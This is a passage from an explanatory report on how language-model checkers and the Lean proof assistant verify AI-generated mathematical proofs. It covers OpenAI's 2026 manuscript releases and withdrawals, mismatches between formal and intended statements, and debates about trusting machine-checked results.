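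One test of this used GPT-5 mini on 300 olympiad solutions. With a single reading, the model accepted 92.3% of the valid solutions and rejected about 68% of the invalid ones, a figure inferred from the paper's combined score. With the progressive method, it accepted 85.7% of the valid ones and rejected 84.2% of the invalid ones. Reading the whole proof 12 times gave a slightly better balance between the two rates but used five times as many tokens.

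The models in the study accepted valid proofs at nearly the same rate but differed widely in how often they rejected invalid ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the ability to find errors separates strong checkers from weak ones.

They also looked closely at cases where a checker had rejected a proof that the official labels called valid:

| Checker | Real, critical error | Minor issue | Unfounded objection |
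|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger checkers, about half or more of these apparent false rejections were correct. The experts who labelled the proofs had missed errors that other people could confirm once a model had identified them. Benchmarks with imperfect labels therefore exaggerate how often strong checkers reject valid proofs. Nie and colleagues similarly changed the labels of five of the 42 supposedly valid solutions in *Hard2Verify*.

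Rejecting a proof after one objection works only if unfounded objections are rare. With 16 judgments by GPT-5 mini, this rule rejected 82.9% of the invalid solutions in *Hard2Verify* and none of the valid ones, but unfounded objections were too common for it to work on the Putnam or First Proof solutions. OSVerify's validator reduces this problem by removing unfounded objections before they can cause a rejection.

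Cutting a proof in half can separate a step from the assumptions it needs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model rewrite the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The rewritten proof records which modules rely on which others and allows no circular dependencies. The model then checks each module, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. If the modules are short, the amount of text the model has to consider at once doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

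In one olympiad solution, an earlier result showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two statements were far apart in the original text, but the module for the lemma put them next to each other, and the checker detected the difference.

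If every module is valid and the rewritten proof is faithful to the original, then the original proof is valid too. But a language model both rewrites the proof and checks it. As it rewrites, it may fix a faulty step without flagging it, or introduce an error.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on three sets of proofs:

- On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the incorrect steps in eight runs, with or without the rewriting. With it, the model wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. The benchmark counts every step that depends on an earlier mistake as incorrect, so a checker has to trace an error's consequences as well as find it.
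- In 100 research papers with 109 errors that the authors had later corrected, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the errors even after eight runs. The rewriting helped, but not enough to change this much.
- On 16 submissions from First Proof's second round, the larger GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 errors that referees had identified, compared with 54% without the rewriting. About three quarters of its reports matched one of the referees' errors in both cases. Further runs raised the 66% only to 71%.

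The difference in the First Proof test is about three errors. The researchers also kept only submissions on which the referees agreed, so the errors were probably clearer than usual. Even so, a fairly strong model missed more than a quarter of the errors after several runs, although most of the errors it reported were real.

### Requiring a justification for every step

OSVerify accepts a proof by default and needs a confirmed error to reject it. Sun reverses this. An AI agent tries to write out each step in more detail, and it accepts the proof only if it can justify every step. In symbols, it can mark a step with conclusion a as verified if

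Γ ∪ Σ ⊢ a,

where Γ contains the statements the step takes from the proof itself, Σ contains theorems from outside the proof, and ⊢ means that the conclusion follows using routine reasoning. For every theorem in Σ, the agent must give a proof or a precise source and check that the theorem's conditions hold. For example, a proof that √2 is irrational may deduce that a is even because a² is even. Here Γ says that a is a whole number and a² is even, and Σ says that any whole number with an even square is even.

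If the agent can't justify a step, it leaves the step open. It can call a step flawed only after naming a specific false statement or invalid inference and confirming the objection in a separate review. It rejects a proof once it has confirmed a flaw, or after five further attempts without progress. The agent may therefore reject a proof only because it couldn't fill a gap that an expert could.

Sun tested four methods, all using GPT-5.4, on 21 solutions to First Proof problems. A rejection counted as correct only if it also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three trials.

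| Method | Valid proofs accepted, out of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, one prompt | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Whole proof, strict instructions to an agent | 7.3 | 8 |
| Sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's method | 8 | 10 |

The paper's two descriptions of the simple method's success seem to conflict. According to the introduction, the method found the errors in eight of the ten invalid proofs, but according to the results section, the simpler methods "entirely failed to detect embedded flawed statements". The table's figure of 7.7 out of 10 supports the introduction. "Entirely failed" can apply only to the few proofs whose errors were well disguised, such as Aletheia's flawed proof for Problem 7, which all three simpler methods repeatedly accepted.

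Sun's method and the sentence-by-sentence method each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. Sun's rejected all ten invalid proofs, one more than the other method, but accepted one fewer valid proof. The experiment therefore supports reading proofs in small pieces more clearly than it supports Sun's way of recording justifications. Rejecting all ten is also compatible with a fairly high error rate, since a checker that accepts one invalid proof in four would still reject all ten about one time in 18.

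Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when it was asked to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, rather than to say whether the proof was correct. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from public discussion of the First Proof problems, so this result may be weak evidence of its ability to check new proofs.

All three valid proofs that Sun's agent refused relied on an unstated convention. Two of them solved Problem 10, which involves a positive semidefinite matrix K, meaning that vᵀKv is never negative for any vector v. The proofs take reciprocals of the matrix's diagonal entries. By definition, however, a positive semidefinite matrix can have a zero on its diagonal, as in

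K = (1 0; 0 0),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The reciprocal of its second diagonal entry doesn't exist. Specialists in this area normally assume that the diagonal entries are positive, so they saw no error. The agent did not know the convention and applied the definition literally.

In the third refusal, the agent would not accept Aletheia's valid proof for Problem 7. It objected that the group in the problem might not be linear (a group of matrices), though researchers in the field assume that it is. The agent accepted the proof after Sun supplied this assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, so it isn't clear whether the assumption alone would have been enough.

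Sun then shortened Aletheia's flawed proof for Problem 7 to its first argument, added the linearity assumption, and ran the agent on it ten times. The agent rejected the argument nine times and accepted it once, after marking the faulty step as verified without examining it carefully. Even when it called the step flawed, it gave a poor reason. It objected that the step contradicted earlier statements, but the step was part of a proof by contradiction, where a contradiction is the intended result.

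### What a pass is worth

OSVerify passes a solution when its search finds no error that the validator confirms, so a passed solution can still be wrong. On the First Proof solutions, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b and the untrained validator passed about 34 valid solutions and 25 invalid ones. About 42% of the solutions it passed were therefore wrong, compared with 63% of all the solutions before checking.

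Valid proofs are usually rarer when a model attempts open problems. If one candidate in ten is valid and the checker has the same error rates, the base-rate formula implies that about four in five passed proofs would be invalid. An expert would therefore read about five passed proofs for each valid one, compared with seven after voting and ten without a checker. For 95% of passed proofs to be valid, the checker would have to reject about 99.4% of invalid proofs while rejecting only 5% of valid ones.

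## AI manuscripts checked by people and by Lean

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an internal model. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean had checked proofs of some of the results, while others had proofs only in prose.

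### The October release and its withdrawals

The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. One of the withdrawn manuscripts was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a well-known test case for the Hodge conjecture.

A toy example shows how a wrong sign can spread from one paper to another. Suppose a paper constructs w = x + y, where x and y are equal and nonzero, so w is nonzero. If the correct formula is w = x − y, then w = 0. A second paper that starts from "the nonzero class w" therefore relies on a false premise, even if all its own steps are sound. A checker that reads only the second paper and accepts its cited results will find no error.

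Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. One is a 62-page solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this solution relies on two other new results in the release. If each of the three manuscripts independently had a 5% chance of containing a fatal error, the solution would have about a 14% chance of failing (1 − 0.95³).

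OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson said OpenAI welcomed scrutiny and would withdraw any paper it couldn't repair.

These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors could be much higher. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and roughly 3,600 of them led to no released result. If the company's checks had passed wrong solutions to 1% of those 3,600, the release would contain about 36 wrong solutions, nearly a tenth of its results.

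OpenAI says in its notes that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification, and warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). About 42% of the results, or 156, have a complete Lean proof. A sign error like the one behind the withdrawals can't survive in such a proof, because Lean would reject the step that depends on it, but it could still appear in the accompanying prose.

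### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "natural number". For example, a proof of the theorem "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a function that takes a pair h, made up of a proof of P (h.1) and a proof of Q (h.2), and returns the pair (h.2, h.1). The kernel computes the type of the result, "Q and P", which matches the theorem. If the function returned (h.1, h.2) instead, the kernel would compute "P and Q" and reject the proof.

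A research proof has far more steps, but the kernel checks them in the same mechanical way. Authors rarely write the full expression by hand. They use commands that search for parts of it, or a language model that writes those commands, and the kernel checks only the resulting expression. As with a counterexample, the result of the check doesn't depend on whether the prover understood the theorem or guessed.

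Lean's kernel restores the asymmetry between finding a proof and checking one. A language-model checker that falsely accepts one in a thousand invalid proofs would pass about 1,000 out of a million, while the kernel would pass none unless it had a bug.

Lean requires the prover to supply every step. Its kernel rejects a proof that has "clearly" in place of an argument, even if a specialist could fill the gap in a minute. The prover therefore has to find any missing steps, a task that makes informal proofs hard to check.

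Developers also have to close loopholes in Lean, which lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add an axiom that assumes what is to be proved. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs submissions through a program that rejects placeholders, new axioms and any theorem that differs from the one requested. Such checks also expose hidden dependencies. A formal version of the second toy paper would have to include the construction of w or list its existence as an assumption.

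### When the formal statement means something else

A Lean check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that this statement is the author's claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) makes this distinction in a comparison of checking tools.

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another must give a natural number, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Suppose someone claims that n² − 5n + 5 is never negative. This is false, since n = 2 gives −1. But if the formal statement uses natural numbers, Lean calculates 4 − 10 + 5 as 0 + 5 = 5. The formal statement then has a one-line proof, because no natural number is negative. Lean's kernel correctly accepts this proof, but the formal statement is different from the original claim.

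A mismatch can also turn a true claim into a false one. The rule (a − b) + b = a holds for integers, but with natural numbers, a = 3 and b = 5 give 5 instead of 3. A model could present this, with a valid Lean proof, as a counterexample to the integer rule.

Anyone who knows about Lean's subtraction can fix both statements by declaring the numbers to be integers. Research statements can go wrong in less obvious ways. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, list six kinds of mismatch. One of their examples comes from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by

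π/√18 + c/r,

where c is a constant that may depend on the packing. The intended statement had a single c for all packings. Both versions give the bound π/√18 for any one packing as r grows without limit, so the traditional conjecture still follows, but the intended statement says more. The difference is only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

*ProofVMM* (2026) mentions a more recent case, in which an audit of an AI-made formalisation about the Navier–Stokes equations found that an assumption about derivatives had silently changed.

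Mismatches are common even when people write the statements carefully. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people formalised by hand and reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then found errors in the formalisations of 11 papers, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. In seven other papers, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false as written. The dataset paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of mismatches by early October.

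A prover can make the problem worse, because a mistake may make a hard statement easy to prove. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, half of them easy to prove and the other half impossible. A prover that solves 10% of the 950 faithful statements and all the easy wrong ones will produce 95 proofs of intended claims and 25 of unintended ones. Wrong statements then make up 5% of the statements but 21% of the accepted proofs. Similarly, most of Aletheia's technically correct solutions answered a question other than the one Erdős intended.

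So someone has to compare the formal statement with the original. Leang and colleagues use a language model for this. They assume that confirming a match is easier than writing the formal statement, which is the same generator–verifier asymmetry applied to statements instead of proofs. They call the result a "soft certificate" because it is only as reliable as the model's judgment.

Some evidence supports their assumption. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that human reviewers confirmed 111 of 116 formal statements that language models had agreed were faithful. *M2F* (2026) describes a more cautious policy, in which models may help sort the statements but a person must audit each one, because the model that writes a statement and the model that reviews it may miss the same errors. The *Annals* audit supports using both models and people, since the models found mistakes that human reviewers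 had missed, and people could then confirm them.

### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August, two months before the October release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The proofs contain no placeholders, use only Lean's three standard axioms, and come with a setup for rechecking them with a second kernel.

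A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore skip more than 99.7% of the material, but the rest is difficult to check. The statement files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions written for the purpose rather than taken from Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. The file on spherical codes has 60 of these definitions. The file on the closest vector problem, a computational problem related to lattice cryptography, has 40, including its own versions of Turing machines and NP. If one of these definitions is subtly wrong, a theorem that uses it may not mean what it appears to mean.

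The release records its review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert is on record as having checked the statements, although they acknowledge that someone may have read them privately. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results".

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no program can ever prove that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. Such a proof would need a formal version of Q, say S′, but then one would have to ask whether S′ expresses Q, and so on. At some point someone must judge that a formal text means what people meant.

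The argument shows that a kernel can't settle the matter, but not that only people can. A language model can also make a fallible judgment about meaning, as the *Annals* audit illustrates. If Mathlib already defines a concept, the kernel can help too, by checking an author's proof that the new definition is equivalent to Mathlib's. Readers then only have to trust Mathlib's definition.

The fourth August result shows how hard it can be to obtain such a judgment. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that groups meeting two conditions are determined by their von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators built from the groups. Each group must be infinite, with every conjugacy class infinite except the identity's, and it must have Kazhdan's property (T), which restricts how it can act on Hilbert spaces. OpenAI's model produced a claimed counterexample consisting of infinitely many different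 groups of this kind with the same algebra.

A day later J. L. Nielsen published a critique, which 梦晨 described in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* (2026). Nielsen had traced the 37,000 lines of Lean code and argued that one of the groups met neither condition. There were three possible explanations for why Lean had accepted the proof:

- The formal definition of property (T) might differ from Kazhdan's.
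- The proof might cover only part of the group.
- The group in the code might not be the one in the manuscript.

The kernel rules out the second explanation if the final theorem is about the whole group, because it would not accept a lemma about one object as a proof about another. The third would be a flaw in the manuscript, but the conjecture would still be false, since refuting it requires only that some suitable groups exist. The remaining possibility is a problem with the definitions, but Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement defines the condition on conjugacy classes in the standard way. They still think an auditor must check whether the lemmas apply to the groups the model constructed, which is hard to reconcile with what the kernel does.

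They also point out that the formal definition of property (T) considers only Hilbert spaces in the same "universe" as the group. Universes are the levels into which Lean sorts its types to avoid paradoxes. The restriction makes no difference for a countable group. If such a group lacks property (T), some action on a separable Hilbert space shows it, and every universe contains a copy of every separable Hilbert space. This argument takes only a few lines, but it requires knowing both the mathematics and Lean.

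OpenAI's side rebutted the critique, and other readers found an apparent error in its group theory. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed the 223-line formal statement, and some participants had asked language models who was right.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results. None reported a confirmed, unresolved error in a main result. The audit also cites an independent paper, written with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, that constructs a pair of groups refuting Connes's conjecture. The conjecture therefore appears to be false regardless of the status of OpenAI's formal statement, although the independent paper doesn't establish the stronger claim of an infinite family.

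One objection to another of the ten results was about a formula that was not in the manuscript. The manuscript's formula contained the probability of failure, written as P(W̄), where the bar means "not". Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned this into the probability of success. The altered formula did have a counterexample, so confirming a reported error also requires checking that the error is in the original text. The main result already had a complete Lean proof, which was a reason to doubt the objection.

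### Checking the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof with about 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it.

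According to *ProofVMM*, members of the Lean community and the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, checked the theorem in two parts. They ran two independent checking programs over the complete proof. They also used comparison tools to confirm that the theorem, with all its definitions written out, was the same as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines, and writing it didn't require a proof. The hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so Mathlib assigns it a value, much as 3 − 5 is set to 0 for natural numbers in Lean. Excluding s = 1 ensures that this choice can't affect the hypothesis.

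The Riemann proof is hundreds of times longer than the formal proof about Connes's conjecture, but its statement is much easier to check because mathematicians had already agreed on the definitions. For the same reason, it was easier to check the statement of the most prominent result in the October release, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch. But they also wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

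### Disputes about correctness and disputes about understanding

Some people hold that once the kernel has accepted a proof, its correctness is settled. This position is strong when the formal statement clearly matches the original claim, as in the Riemann case. Anyone who denied the result would have to suppose that the separate checking programs shared a bug that let this proof through, or that Lean's axioms were inconsistent.

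Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic case against relying on mechanical proof in 1979, when they criticised attempts to prove computer programs correct. As Kallel and El Louadi summarise their argument, a theorem becomes trustworthy through a social process in which people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. Formal verifications never go through this process because they are too long and tedious to read.

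This objection about correctness is now much weaker for proofs, since a kernel can check steps that nobody reads, but it is still persuasive for definitions. Mathematicians have proved many other theorems with Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and a serious mistake in it would probably have caused trouble by now. The 218 definitions in the August files had not been tested in this way. The argument was also originally about programs, and the description of what a program should do can be almost as complicated as the program, while the statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof.

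In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this an appeal to authority. By the standard of doubting everything one hasn't personally established, Friedman cannot know that OpenAI's results are true without studying them. Friedman thinks a certificate automates the sceptic's role in mathematics but is an unsatisfying substitute for a human sceptic.

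One reply is that mathematicians also rely on authority when they cite a long paper they haven't read. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians do this, but think proofs are special because anyone can, in principle, check one without trusting somebody else. Whether the Riemann proof meets this standard depends on whether running a checking program counts as checking the proof oneself. The two sides disagree about what it takes to know a theorem, but both can accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

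The set theorist Asaf Karagila is more sceptical. One of OpenAI's October results is that the Partition Principle, a statement about the sizes of sets, does not imply the axiom of choice. In *Blog posts from 2026* (2026), Karagila declined to read the Lean proof of this result, and titled a later post "Why I don't trust Lean code from AI". Some readers called the refusal a deal breaker and a reason to disregard the rest of Karagila's criticism. But nobody needs to read the body of a Lean proof to accept it, and reading it would add little to the kernel's check. It is more reasonable to distrust the statement and its definitions, which an AI may also have written.

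In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) argues that academic mathematics aims to understand why things are true, and that an answer alone contributes little to this. Current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs may be correct and contain new ideas, but they are often messy, poorly motivated and full of unnecessary calculations. A human author usually cleans up such a draft before publishing it. When a company releases the draft instead, readers have to do that work, and they get less credit for it than the person who solved the problem.

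Lean proofs show some signs of the same problem. *Lean Census* (2026) compares AI-written and human-written libraries by counting the intermediate facts proved inside a larger proof, where no other theorem can use them. The AI-written libraries have between 0.81 and 3.22 of these per theorem, and the human-written ones between 0.21 and 0.64. In one AI-written library, nearly a fifth of the theorems contain five or more, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in Mathlib. The kernel accepts both styles, but a reusable idea is harder for a person to find when it is inside a larger proof.

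The reaction to the October release was also partly about understanding. A group of professional mathematicians called on colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, saying that nobody had asked for this work and that releasing more than 700 papers at once was a show of power. Five weeks after the release, Karagila wrote that most people he had talked to were in no hurry to read the papers.

Their reluctance matters less for correctness when a result has a faithful Lean proof. It still matters a great deal for the other 58%, which need a reader to find any errors, and for understanding any of the results. Cohn says only that working through such a proof is "hopefully" easier than solving the problem from scratch.
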